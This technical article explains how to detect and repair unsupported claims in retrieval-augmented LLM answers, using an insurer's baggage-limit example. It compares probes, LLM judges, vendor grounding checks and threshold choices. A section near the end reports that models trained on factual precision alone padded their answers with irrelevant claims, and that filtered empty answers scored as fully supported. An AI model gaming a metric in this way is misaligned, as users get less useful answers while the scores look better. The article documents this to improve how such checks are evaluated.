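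*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) found that a basic LLM judge was competitive with specialised detectors on several RAG tests. The method can work well, but the insurer would have to test its own combination of model and prompt. The prompt should tell the judge to use only the passages, because otherwise the judge may accept a claim that is true of most travel policies but isn't supported by the passages.

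### Reading a second model's activations

As a language model processes a text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether an answer is grounded in its sources. Earlier probes used the activations of the model that wrote the answer. They don't work for an application that uses a closed model through a vendor's service, because the vendor doesn't release the activations.

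The method in *Grounding Probes* reads a different model, which Rathmayr and colleagues call the observer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Join the passages, the question and the finished answer into one text.
2. Have the observer read the text once, without writing anything.
3. Take the activations from one middle layer, for the answer's tokens only, and average them into a single list of numbers, **h**.
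4. Convert **h** into a probability that the answer contains something unsupported.

The last step is logistic regression:

probability = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(**w** · **h** + *b*))

The weights **w** and the constant *b* come from training on 15,090 RAGTruth answers. The researchers leave out the passage tokens because good and bad answers to the same question share them.

A list of activations has 2,048 to 5,120 numbers, enough for a probe to memorise its training examples. With default settings, one probe ranked its training answers almost perfectly but did much worse on new ones. Compressing each list to 512 numbers before training nearly eliminated this difference, and so did penalising large weights more strongly.

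For all four observer models, the probe scored at least 0.166 AUROC higher than asking the same model for a verdict. The observer's activations evidently contain information that its answers to the untuned prompt did not convey.

A probe returns one score for the whole answer, so the insurer would learn that something was probably wrong, but not that it was the amount. Averaging the activations may also weaken the signal from a short error in a long answer, although Rathmayr and colleagues did not test this directly. They found that averaging the probe's score with LettuceDetect's highest token score ranked answers better than either method alone:

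combined score = 0.45 × highest token score + 0.55 × probe score

If the €1,500 token scored 0.91 and the probe's score for the answer were only 0.35, the combined score would be 0.60, enough to flag the answer at a threshold of 0.5.

A probe works only with the observer, layer and input template used in training. Even loading the observer at a different numerical precision lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16. The software also cuts off everything after 4,096 tokens. The answer comes last, so it would be cut off if the passages were long enough. None of the test examples was that long, but an insurer that retrieves whole policy documents should check for this.

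### Checking without a source

When the application has no source to compare with, for example because its search found nothing, it can still ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree. This assumes that a model that is guessing will give a different answer each time.

SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, is an early version, and Kovács and Recski describe it as looking for inconsistencies between sampled responses. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, groups the samples by meaning, so that "€1,200" and "twelve hundred euros" count as the same answer. In a simple version, if a share *p* of the samples falls into each group, then

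entropy = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ)

Suppose the insurer's assistant answers ten times without the policy:

| Ten answers | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Ten different amounts | 2.30 |
| Five of €1,500, three of €1,200, two of €1,000 | 1.03 |
| Ten of €1,500 | 0 |

The application would flag the first two rows and pass the third, even though the third row's answer is wrong every time. A model can repeat an error consistently because it learned an old limit or another insurer's, or because every request includes the same misleading document. If the model gives the same wrong amount with probability *q* each time, *m* independent samples will all agree on it with probability *q*^*m*. At *q* = 95%, all five of five samples agree on the error 77% of the time.

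Jia and colleagues make the related criticism that consistency checks depend on what the model learned in training, which may be outdated or incomplete. Asking a different model helps only if that model does not share the error. Kovács and Recski mention a 2023 method in which one model cross-examines another.

Sampling is also slow. Rathmayr and colleagues estimate that measuring semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as generating one answer. Semantic entropy probes, from 2024, avoid the extra samples by predicting the entropy from the activations of the model that wrote the answer. The probes are faster, but both methods can miss errors the model makes consistently, because those errors have low entropy.

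### The checks in Amazon Bedrock and Azure

Amazon Bedrock's contextual grounding check takes a source of up to 100,000 characters, a question of up to 1,000 and a response of up to 5,000. It returns one score for grounding and another for relevance. The developer sets a threshold for each score and chooses whether the service blocks responses that fall below either threshold or only reports them.

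The insurer's answer should get a high relevance score and a low grounding score. In AWS's example of the opposite case, a customer asks for the capital of Japan and is told that London is the capital of the UK. The source supports that statement, but it doesn't answer the question. AWS doesn't explain in its guide how the service combines several claims into one grounding score, so the insurer should test the service on long answers with a single wrong amount.

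The service has two tiers. Classic, the default, lowers the grounding score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases, so "I'm sorry to hear about your suitcase" could count against an otherwise correct answer. Standard allows for reasoning and conversation, and AWS suggests starting with thresholds of 0.7 for such uses. The same answer can score differently in the two tiers. A developer who updates a Standard guardrail without specifying the tier resets it to Classic, so the old thresholds may no longer suit it.

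The service divides responses into chunks and treats the whole response as relevant if any one chunk is. Bedrock's other filters skip text that the developer has marked only as a grounding source, so the personal-data filter would not scan Anna Berger's claim note unless the developer added a second mark.

Azure's groundedness detection takes the answer, the sources and, for question answering, the customer's question. The developer sets the domain (medical or generic) and the task (summarisation or question answering). According to Microsoft, the fast mode returns only whether the answer is grounded, while the reasoning mode also gives a reason for each flagged segment. Microsoft recommends the fast mode for live applications and the reasoning mode for development.

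Microsoft built the detector as an entailment model that labels claims as entailed by the source, refuted by it or neutral. The company argued that the earlier practice of asking a language model to judge the claims missed too many ungrounded ones. Microsoft was promoting its own product, and language models have improved since.

### Translating an answer into logic

Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks compare answers with rules that the insurer prepares in advance. The insurer uploads its policy, and the service extracts variables and if-then rules. The baggage policy might become:

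```text
(=> (<= daysToClaim 30) (= baggageLimit 1200))
(=> (> daysToClaim 30) (= baggageLimit 0))
```

The first rule sets the limit at €1,200 if the customer claims within 30 days. The second sets it at zero for later claims, which the policy sentence implies but does not state. The service also produces a report that links each rule to statements in the document, so the insurer's claims staff can check the rules without knowing formal logic.

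When an answer arrives, several language models independently translate the conversation into premises, such as `daysToClaim = 10`, and claims, such as `baggageLimit = 1500`. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* defines the confidence score as the share of models whose translations agree. If the score reaches the developer's threshold, a solver (a program that tests logical statements) checks the translation against the rules.

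The solver's four main findings differ in whether the claim can be true and whether it can be false, given the rules and premises.

| Can be true? | Can be false? | Finding | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | VALID | A customer claiming after 10 days reads that the limit is €1,200 |
| No | Yes | INVALID | The same customer reads that the limit is €1,500 |
| Yes | Yes | SATISFIABLE | A customer who gave no date reads that the limit is €1,200 |
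| No | No | IMPOSSIBLE | A customer describes the same claim as both 10 and 45 days after the loss |

SATISFIABLE usually means that the answer leaves out a condition, here the 30-day deadline. The service supplies one scenario in which the claim is true and another in which it is false, so the application can identify the missing condition. IMPOSSIBLE can also mean that the insurer's rules contradict each other.

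The other three findings concern the translation or the limits of the service. TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS means the models' translations differed, perhaps over whether "a month later" is 30 days or 31. AWS recommends improving the variable descriptions, which could specify how to convert months into days. TOO_COMPLEX means the text or the rules exceeded what the service can process. NO_TRANSLATIONS means some or all of the text matched no variable. "As Anna Berger did" would probably produce this finding, because the baggage rules have no variable for other customers.

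The solver's result is mathematically sound if the rules and the translation are right. A missing rule can change the finding. For example, an answer might tell a customer who gave no date that the limit is €1,500. Without the second baggage rule, that answer would be SATISFIABLE instead of INVALID, because the rules would allow any limit after 30 days.

One answer can produce several findings, and AWS advises acting on the worst. But the sample code in AWS's integration guide ranks NO_TRANSLATIONS as less serious than VALID, so an answer with one proven claim and one untranslated claim would count as valid. The insurer should check for untranslated text separately, especially in answers that mention people or amounts.

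According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks support only US English and cannot run on streamed output. They also do not use the retrieved passages, so if the insurer raised its limit to €1,500 and updated its search index but not its rules, the service would mark correct answers as INVALID.

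## How accurate grounding checks are, and where to set the threshold

Most published accuracy figures for grounding checks come from a single collection of answers, so they depend on what its annotators counted as an error. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 17,790 answers, one from each of six models to each of 2,965 prompts. The models had to answer an everyday question using three supplied web passages, describe a restaurant or bar from a JSON record and customer reviews, or summarize a news article.

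Two annotators independently marked the unsupported words in each answer, and a third reviewed the answers on which they disagreed considerably. The first two agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained an error, but only 78.8% on which words were wrong. In one example, the passage says that 3D ultrasound pictures are best between 24 and 30 weeks, but the answer says between 20 and 32.

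The annotators marked a statement as an error if the source did not mention it, even if it was probably true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. They also marked "no Wi-Fi" as an error if the record left that field empty. Both cases have a separate tag, so a developer with looser standards can exclude them.

The six models in RAGTruth date from 2023, and 43.1% of their answers contained an error. GPT-4 made errors in 48 of its 989 answers, while the smallest Llama 2 model made errors in 510. Scores on RAGTruth therefore mostly measure how well a check catches the mistakes of weak models.

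The labels also seem to be incomplete. According to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), a second annotation of 408 answers raised the number of marked errors from 86 to 865. Under the original labels, if a detector found one of the extra errors, it could be counted as a false alarm. Under the new labels, Vectara's HHEM caught 26.9% of the bad answers and LettuceDetect caught 23.3%, according to Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*.

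### Matching, judges and trained detectors

Two evaluations from 2026 used the same 2,700 RAGTruth test answers, of which 34.9% are bad, so their results are comparable. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, tested exact and approximate text matching, combined with arithmetic checks, and then tested two LLM judges. They work for FlowX.AI, which sells a platform that uses similar checks, but the data are public and they released their code. Rathmayr and colleagues tested their probe, which reads a second model's activations, along with MiniCheck and LettuceDetect.

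| Method | AUROC | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching and arithmetic | 0.640 | Răduță and colleagues |
| MiniCheck (770 million parameters) | 0.663 | Rathmayr and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge | 0.843 | Răduță and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.846 | Răduță and colleagues |
| LettuceDetect, larger version | 0.864 | Rathmayr and colleagues |
| Probe with the largest observer | 0.894 | Rathmayr and colleagues |
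| LettuceDetect and probe combined | 0.924 | Rathmayr and colleagues |

The detectors in the bottom three rows have an advantage here because they were trained on 15,090 other RAGTruth answers, written by the same models and labelled under the same rules. The judges had no such training, so they may come closer to the detectors on an insurer's answers than they do on this test.

The matching results also show how misleading an F1 score can be. Matching scored 0.776 on descriptions of businesses, compared with 0.338 on questions and 0.341 on summaries. Răduță and colleagues conclude that matching is a strong check for structured records. But 64.3% of the business descriptions are bad, and a check that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of bad answers, *p*:

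F1 from flagging everything = 2*p* / (1 + *p*) = 2 × 0.643 / 1.643 = 0.783

Flagging every description would therefore have scored slightly higher than matching did. Based on the reported precision and recall, matching flagged about 840 of the 900 descriptions, including roughly nine in ten of the good ones. Its AUROC was 0.667 on the descriptions and about 0.57 on the other two tasks, so it did work better on records, but not well enough to approve or reject a whole answer. The test did not measure narrower checks like the insurer's baggage validator, which compares one field with one policy limit.

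Adding matching to a judge did not help much either. Averaging the two scores lowered AUROC from 0.846 to 0.841 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 0.843 to 0.837 for GPT-5.4-mini. A second ranking measure, which gives more weight to the answers with the worst scores, rose by about 0.01 for both models. Răduță and colleagues suggest learning a weight for each signal instead of averaging them equally.

Averaging worked for LettuceDetect and the probe because both are accurate and they have different weaknesses. LettuceDetect was better on business descriptions, with an AUROC of 0.897 against 0.880, while the probe was better on summaries, at 0.838 against 0.746. A combination using the smallest observer needed less compute and still reached 0.915. Its two parts took 60 and 81 milliseconds per answer on an A100 graphics card.

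Mixing answers from six models inflates all of these figures. Mistral's answers were bad 55.8% of the time and GPT-4's only 9.3%, so a detector can improve its results by rating everything in Mistral's style as worse, without detecting any errors. On GPT-4's answers alone, the best combination had an AUROC of 0.872 instead of 0.924. An insurer that uses one model should expect a result closer to 0.872.

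Performance also drops on unfamiliar data. When Rathmayr and colleagues tested their probes, trained on RAGTruth, on another dataset, HaluEval, AUROC stayed at 0.837 to 0.943 for questions but fell to 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries.

### Long sources and unreliable labels

The passages for RAGTruth's questions have at most about 2,800 characters. Chen and colleagues built a harder test, TRIVIA+, with sources of up to 94,000 characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a judge with a carefully written prompt, had the highest F1 score on TRIVIA+, 0.694. It caught 82% of the bad answers, but its precision of 60% implies that it also flagged about 29% of the good ones. A Mistral model trained for the task scored 0.663. On RAGTruth's questions, the trained model scored higher than the judge, 0.671 to 0.617.

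All the detectors did worse when the source was long:

| Method (F1) | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000–5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| Judge shown three examples | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.594 |
| SelfCheckGPT, using Claude | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |
| Trained Mistral model | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |

F1 also falls when fewer answers are bad, which could explain part of the drop. An insurer that gives its checker whole policy documents should still measure accuracy on those documents separately.

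Chen and colleagues also tested using a language model to label the test answers, which is much cheaper than paying people. The model's labels were right only 74.9% of the time. The judge with three examples had an F1 of 0.929 when scored against those labels, but the same verdicts had an F1 of 0.692 when scored against people's labels. The first score is higher because the judge and the labelling model tend to make the same mistakes, and each shared mistake counts as a correct answer. A developer who relied on the model's labels would therefore think the judge was much better than it is.

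Human annotators also make mistakes. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. TRIVIA+ therefore uses a majority vote among several people for each sentence.

Another shortcut is to create test cases by asking a model to write wrong answers. GPT-3.5 wrote HaluEval's test cases this way, and the trained Mistral model scored 0.996 on them. The same model never scored above 0.671 on natural errors, so a test made only of deliberate errors can make a mediocre detector look almost perfect.

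### Code, tool output and the model's own signals

A detector trained on ordinary prose can fail on other kinds of answer. Kovács and colleagues tested this on 2,015 answers containing code, about half of which had an error. They measured span-F1, which compares the characters a detector marks with the characters that are wrong. In one example, the only error in the line is an invented function name, `set_active_device`.

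LettuceDetect's larger version scored 0.17, and the best general-purpose judge scored 0.22. The researchers' new two-billion-parameter model, trained on code and tool output as well as prose, scored 0.60. On answers about tool output, such as test results and search listings, it scored 0.72, while the judge they tested scored 0.33.

The judges often marked correct new code as unsupported because it did not appear in the source files. A bug fix is necessarily new, so the checker has to decide whether it follows from the request. MiniCheck's larger version had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50 on the code answers, the same scores a check would get by flagging every answer.

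Most of the errors in this benchmark were inserted deliberately, and the new model was trained on errors made the same way, so 0.60 may be too optimistic for natural mistakes. The failure of the older detectors still suggests that if the insurer's assistant starts answering from a claims database instead of policy text, its old accuracy figures may no longer apply.

When there is no source to compare with, an application can use signals from the model that wrote the answer. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, most of them based on such signals. These are some of the AUROC results on RAGTruth prompts, with new answers from four models:

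| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Agreement between samples (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Activations (PRISM) | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Activations (MIND) | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

PRISM was the best of these methods on one model and the worst on another. Token probabilities did about as well as comparing several samples, which is slower. The models' stated confidence was a weak indicator throughout. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, so the exact values are somewhat uncertain, but a developer can't assume that a method that works on one model will work on another.

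### How often current models are wrong

A detector's precision depends on the share of answers that are bad, which public leaderboards indicate only roughly. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Google's benchmark suite, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score and an accuracy of 69.0% on the grounding test. For its own leaderboard, Vectara has models summarise unpublished articles and uses HHEM to count the ungrounded summaries. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) copies Vectara's results from May 2026: 9.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

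Failure rates of 31% and about 10% come from different tasks and different rules, and neither gives the insurer its own rate. Vectara's figures also include HHEM's mistakes. If a detector has recall *R* and false-alarm rate *f*, then

share flagged = *pR* + (1 − *p*)*f*

and therefore

*p* = (share flagged − *f*) / (*R* − *f*)

Suppose a detector flags 10% of answers. If its recall is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 5%, then 6.7% of answers are actually bad. If the false-alarm rate is 10% instead, none are. The insurer therefore needs people to read a sample of its own answers.

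### The same detector at different error rates

In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) trained a Llama 2 detector on RAGTruth to select answers for a study of repairs. On the 2,700 test answers, it flagged 740 of the 943 bad answers and 176 of the 1,757 good ones. Its recall was 78.5%, its false-alarm rate 10.0% and its precision 81%. These figures come from the best of five training runs, one of which produced no usable detector.

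The table applies the same recall and false-alarm rate to 10,000 answers, assuming that the application withholds everything the detector flags:

| Share of answers that are bad | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2,747 | 651 | 753 | 81% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 785 | 902 | 215 | 47% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 392 | 952 | 108 | 29% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 78 | 992 | 22 | 7% | 0.2% |

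At 5%, the insurer's staff would review 1,344 flagged answers and find nothing wrong with 952 of them. The relationship is simpler in terms of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *R* / *f*

When 5% of answers are bad, good answers outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1, so recall must be 19 times the false-alarm rate for half the alarms to be real. This detector's recall is about eight times its false-alarm rate. To make half its alarms real at the same recall, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 4%.

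Products that developers can buy or download have the same problem. Emery, Goitia and colleagues (2025), in *HalluMix*, tested seven detectors on 6,500 examples, half of them bad. The last two columns below follow from their precision and recall figures:

| Detector | Recall | Precision, half bad | False-alarm rate | Precision if 5% were bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure groundedness | 80% | 78% | 22% | 16% |
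| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 94% | 74% | 32% | 13% |
| HHEM, open version | 84% | 72% | 33% | 12% |
| Google's Vertex AI grounding | 92% | 67% | 45% | 10% |

Emery and colleagues work for Quotient AI, whose detector came first in their comparison. Azure could not process 304 of the longest examples, which probably improved its result. The products may have changed since 2025, and the examples were partly artificial. Some bad ones paired a summary with the wrong document, and the good ones had ten irrelevant passages added. The false-alarm rates could be lower on an insurer's answers, but a precision of 78% on a balanced test is clearly a poor guide to how many alarms will be real in service.

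Recall and false-alarm rates may also change when the insurer switches to a stronger model. The fall in AUROC on GPT-4's answers suggests that a stronger model's errors can be harder to detect.

### Choosing the threshold

Many checks use a default threshold of 0.5, which looks neutral but contains an assumption about costs. Suppose a check's score *q* is the true probability that an answer is bad. Flagging the answer is cheaper than releasing it when

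*q* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

A threshold of 0.5 is right only if missing a wrong answer costs the same as flagging a correct one. If a wrong baggage limit costs the insurer €80 on average and a false alarm costs €4 in staff time, the insurer should flag any answer whose probability of being wrong is above 4/84, or about 5%.

Scores are often poor estimates of probability, however. Rathmayr and colleagues found that 0.5 was almost the best threshold for their probe on the mixed test answers, where its F1 was up to 0.763. On the two models whose answers were bad about 10% of the time, F1 at the same threshold fell to about 0.40. They conclude that anyone with a different error rate must set their own threshold. The insurer could do so in six steps:

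1. Take a random sample of recent answers from the current model, together with the passages it received.
2. Have two people label each answer without seeing the check's score, and have a third settle disagreements.
3. Run the check on the sample and save the raw scores.
4. Split the sample in two, keeping answers to the same question together. On the first half, count the misses and false alarms at each possible threshold.
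5. Estimate what each kind of mistake costs, and pick the threshold with the lowest total.
6. Measure the miss rate and false-alarm rate at that threshold on the second half.

For step 5, if *m* is the miss rate, then

cost per answer = *p* × *m* × cost of a miss + (1 − *p*) × *f* × cost of a false alarm

Mulakkayala and colleagues' study supplies real counts to try this on. After flagging an answer, their system split it into claims, and a second model scored how likely the source was to support each one. A claim failed if its score was below the threshold, so here a higher threshold is stricter. People's labels were available for 6,921 claims, of which 1,206 overlapped a marked error. The costs below count one false alarm as 1:

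| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1,206 | 0 | 12,060 | 24,120 |
| 0.10 | 254 | 1,098 | 3,638 | 6,178 |
| 0.50 | 171 | 1,549 | 3,259 | 4,969 |
| 0.70 | 147 | 1,800 | 3,270 | 4,740 |
| 0.90 | 108 | 2,217 | 3,297 | 4,377 |

F1 is highest at a threshold of 0.10, but that is the most expensive of the four thresholds whether a miss costs 10 or 20. If a miss costs 10, the cheapest threshold is 0.50, although 0.70 and 0.90 are nearly as cheap. If a miss costs 20, as in the insurer's example, 0.90 is cheapest. If a miss cost no more than a false alarm, it would be cheaper to have no check.

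These claims came from answers that a detector had already flagged, so about 17% of them were unsupported. Suppose the insurer used the same model on all its answers, where only 2% of claims were unsupported, and a miss still cost 20. For every 10,000 claims, a threshold of 0.10 would cost 2,725, a threshold of 0.90 would cost 4,160, and having no check would cost 4,000. The strictest threshold, which was the best choice before, is now worse than having no check, only because fewer claims are unsupported. A developer can estimate miss and false-alarm rates from a sample with extra bad answers, but must estimate *p* from ordinary traffic.

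Some organisations cannot put a monetary value on a missed error, but know how many answers their staff can review. If the insurer's staff can read 300 of every 10,000 answers, the detector can flag at most 3%. The Llama 2 detector would flag 13% at an error rate of 5%, so it would need a much looser threshold, which would let more bad answers through.

#### How many answers to label

The number of bad answers in the sample matters more than the sample's total size. If 5% of answers are bad, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 50 bad ones, or 25 in each half. A check that missed five of those 25 would have a measured miss rate of 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 39%.

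Labelling a larger share of the suspicious answers helps. The insurer could run the check on 10,000 answers, then label the 500 with the worst scores and a random 500 of the other 9,500. Each answer in the random group represents 19, so if three of them are bad, the estimate is 57 bad answers among the 9,500. Because that estimate rests on only three bad answers, the true number could be anywhere from about 12 to 165. To narrow that range, the insurer would have to label more of those 9,500.

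The second half of the sample is necessary because the threshold that scores best on one set of answers does so partly by luck. Rathmayr and colleagues measured this effect by choosing the best of 84 detector settings on half their test data and scoring it on the other half. The score on the first half was too high by only 0.007 F1 on average, but they had 2,700 answers, about a third of them bad. With 25 bad answers in each half, the difference could be much larger.

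One threshold may not suit every kind of answer. In Emery and colleagues' test, the sentence-by-sentence checks flagged nearly every bad summary but also many good ones, because a sentence can be hard to verify without the sentences around it. The insurer could set separate thresholds for short replies and policy summaries if it has enough labelled examples of each.

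## Deleting, replacing or rewriting unsupported claims

When a claim falls below the threshold, the application must withhold the whole answer, delete the claim, replace it with text from the source, or have a model rewrite it. Mulakkayala and colleagues, whose claim scores appear in the previous section, compared the last three options on RAGTruth answers. In one news summary, a model wrote "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The article supports the prison term but not the date. The table shows what each edit produced and how it might change the insurer's answer.

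| Edit | News summary | Insurer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing | Nothing |
| Replace | She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison. | We pay up to €1,200 for baggage if you claim within 30 days. |
| Rewrite | She could face 15 years in prison. | You can claim up to €1,200 within 30 days. |

Deletion is the simplest edit and adds no new text, but here it also removes the correct half of the sentence. Deletion can also make an answer misleading. If the software wrongly deletes a sentence about the 30-day deadline, the rest of the answer is still grounded, but the customer may claim too late.

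Replacement text matches the source because the software copies it from there, but it may not address the same subject as the claim it replaces. In a restaurant description, the software replaced a claim about the ambiance with a sentence calling the menu "too scattered and overwhelming". Rewriting can make smaller corrections. In a set of computer instructions, it changed "Default browser section" to "Web browser section" and left the rest readable. But the rewriting model can introduce errors of its own.

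### A comparison on 916 answers

Mulakkayala and colleagues split the 916 answers their detector had flagged into 7,926 claims. A single verifier, Qwen 2.5 32B, scored all the claims, and the 3,014 that scored below 0.50 went to repair. All three repair strategies used these verdicts, so any difference in their results comes from the edits.

The strategies overlap more than their names suggest. Replacement could also delete a claim, and rewriting could do all three:

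| | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims deleted | 3,014 | 2,248 | 1,642 |
| Claims replaced with source text | 0 | 766 | 459 |
| Claims rewritten | 0 | 0 | 913 |
| Text kept | 64.3% | 74.8% | 80.1% |

The rewriting model produced 1,686 rewrites, but the system accepted only 913. Even the rewriting strategy deleted more than half of the failed claims.

Three language models then judged whether each answer contained unsupported content. These are the shares they labelled as bad:

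| Judge | Unedited | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

According to every judge, deletion lowered the share of bad answers most, followed by replacement and then rewriting. The more a strategy lowered that share, the less text it kept. The differences between adjacent strategies in this order were all statistically significant, except Llama's between replacement and rewriting. On question answering, the task closest to the insurer's, Qwen's share of bad answers fell from 87.3% to 38.8% with deletion and to 53.0% with rewriting.

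Qwen 2.5 32B was both the verifier and one of the three judges, and its scores showed the largest improvement. Those scores may overstate the benefit, because the model was partly judging its own decisions about what to edit. The other two judges had no part in those decisions, and their scores gave the same order.

### Edits to answers that were already correct

At the 0.50 threshold, the verifier had a recall of 0.858 but a precision of only 0.401, so the annotators had marked no error in about 60% of the claims it failed. Its false-alarm rate was about 27% per claim. If false alarms were independent, the system would edit about 92% of answers with eight supported claims. It actually edited 83.5% of the 176 answers that RAGTruth's annotators had considered clean. Deletion left 74.6% of the text in these clean answers, and rewriting left 90.0%. Rewriting did less damage where the verifier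 may have been wrong, so it becomes more attractive as the verifier's precision falls.

Some of these edits may have been justified. Before any repair, the judges labelled between 74% and 98% of the clean answers as bad. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-annotated 2,675 RAGTruth answers and reported 1.68 times more hallucination cases than the original labels. Without a new human review of the 176 answers, nobody can tell how many edits removed real errors rather than good text.

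The insurer's ratio of correct to wrong edits would probably be worse if it edited without first running a detector. If only 2% of claims were unsupported, as in the earlier cost example, software using the same verifier would edit about 170 of every 10,000 claims correctly and about 2,650 wrongly.

The threshold also affected some tasks more than others. The verifier failed 49.6% of claims in question answering, compared with 34.3% in summaries.

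### Why the judges disagree on the level

After rewriting, Qwen labelled 65.2% of the answers as bad and Gemma labelled 97.7% as bad. Each judge gave one verdict per answer, so a single doubtful claim was enough to fail an answer, and a stricter judge can therefore fail nearly all of them. The table shows how often two hypothetical judges would fail an answer whose claims are all supported, if each judge wrongly rejects each claim with probability *f*, independently of the other claims.

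| Judge | Six claims | Five claims |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient (*f* = 10%) | 47% | 41% |
| Strict (*f* = 45%) | 97% | 95% |

Both judges rate the shorter answer as better, but the strict judge's figure barely changes because it is already close to 100%. Gemma behaved like the strict judge, recognising only 2.3% of the clean answers as clean, compared with 25.6% for Qwen and 21.6% for Llama. All three models received the same prompt, with no tuning for each model. The results support the order of the strategies more strongly than any particular percentage.

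### Why a hallucination score rewards saying less

In the calculation above, deleting a claim improved the score even though every claim was supported, so some of deletion's advantage in the study may have come from this effect. Deleting the same number of claims at random would show how much, but the researchers compared only the three repairs and the unedited answers.

The problem becomes extreme when developers set a strict target. Conformal filtering is a method for choosing a deletion threshold from labelled answers. The developer finds the highest-scoring unsupported claim in each answer and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. With *n* labelled answers and a target of 95%, the threshold is the score in position

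*k* = 0.95 × (*n* + 1), rounded up

For 30 answers, *k* is 30, so the threshold is the highest score, and one convincing false claim can set it for every future answer.

*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested this on GPT-6 Luna with 60 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. Without filtering, 65.3% of the answers were fully supported. With the 95% target, only 17.2% of the answers still had any text, and 89.1% of those were fully supported. By convention, an empty answer counts as fully supported because it contains no unsupported claims, so the overall score was about 98%. But the share of questions that received a non-empty, fully supported answer fell from 65% to about 15%.

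Part of this loss came from the filter's weak score, which ranked claims by their similarity to the retrieved passages. A false claim can closely resemble a passage, as the €1,500 claim resembles the policy. A better verifier should delete fewer correct claims. The sample was also small, and the model labelled its own claims. But the pattern was similar with other models. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), only between 9.7% and 51.4% of answers still had any text at the same target.

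A score based on the share of supported claims can also reward padding. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that training a model to maximise factual precision alone raised precision by 24.7 percentage points, but the new answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's. Some of their facts were less relevant to the question. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept most of the gain in precision. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that, for every method that produced long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained true but irrelevant claims. A developer who tunes a prompt or a repair step on such a score could also end up with padded answers, even without training a model.

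#### What a usefulness measure would add

A usefulness measure has to test whether the edited answer still answers the question. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes several usefulness measures. The non-empty rate is the share of answers that keep at least one claim. Sufficient correctness is the share that contain enough correct information to work out the answer. Another measure is sufficient correctness calculated only for answers that had enough information before filtering, which separates the filter's damage from the failures of the model that wrote the answers.

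The insurer could build a simple version by listing the facts that each test question requires. For the lost suitcase, these are the €1,200 limit and the 30-day deadline. It could then calculate

useful answer rate = answers with every required fact and no unsupported claim / all questions

An answer scores zero on this measure if it is empty or if it gives the limit but omits the deadline. Padding doesn't change the score. The measure doesn't assess whether the edited text reads well. Mulakkayala and colleagues recommend having several people rate the unedited answer and the three repaired versions for support, completeness, helpfulness and fluency, without knowing which is which.

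### Correction in Azure

Microsoft added correction to its groundedness service because customers wanted an alternative to blocking answers. Filtering out sentences can make the remaining text incoherent, according to katelynrothney (2024), in *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations*, a post on Microsoft's Azure blog. The service combines deletion and rewriting:

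1. The detector finds an ungrounded sentence.
2. The service sends a new request to a language model, which compares the sentence with the source.
3. If the sentence has no related content in the source, the service may remove it.
4. Otherwise, the model rewrites the sentence to match the source.

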